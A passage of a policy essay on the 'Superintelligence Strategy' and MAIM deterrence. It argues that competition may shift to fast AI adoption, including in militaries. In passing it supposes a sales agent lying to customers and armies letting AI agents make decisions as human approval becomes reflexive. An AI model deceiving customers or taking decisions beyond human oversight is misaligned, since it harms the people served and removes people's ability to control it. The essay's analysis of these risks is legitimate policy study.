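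Verification for MAIM would not automatically extend to deployed agents. An inspector would check whether a data center was creating a dangerous new model, and would learn little about whether a sales agent lies to customers. States might still find it easier to agree on rules for agents once they had inspectors, records of chips and some experience of keeping agreements.

Rivalry could also move into areas that deterrence does not cover. During the Cold War, some strategists worried that a nuclear stalemate made smaller wars seem safer, a problem they called the stability-instability paradox. Similarly, a state that cannot safely race to superintelligence may put more effort into the AI it is free to use. *Superintelligence Strategy* encourages this, calling rapid and prudent adoption critical to a nation's strength. Its proposed measures of success include the percentage of national income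 that comes from AI, but none of them tracks how much authority people have kept.

In 2023, by contrast, Hendrycks urged companies and states to cooperate in order to "extinguish competitive pressures". He said selection would be most intense where AIs adapted quickly, varied widely and faced strong competition. By that account, a contest to adopt AI faster would strengthen selection among agents even if nobody built a superintelligence.

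*Superintelligence Strategy* could be defended on the grounds that fast adoption need not be careless, since its competitiveness proposals include the duties and identifiers for agents. A country could apply these rules to foreign agents that serve its customers, so its own companies would not be disadvantaged in the home market. Those companies could still lose sales abroad to rivals from countries with weaker rules, and MAIM gives no one a reason to punish those countries.

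Armed forces are the hardest case. Customers cannot sue a foreign army for using agents with weak constraints, and a government that expects a war has little reason to license them strictly. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting AI into military command while requiring human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. They acknowledge that approval can become reflexive when events move quickly. If an army found its officers too slow, the threat to sabotage a superintelligence project would not weaken its reason to let its agents decide.
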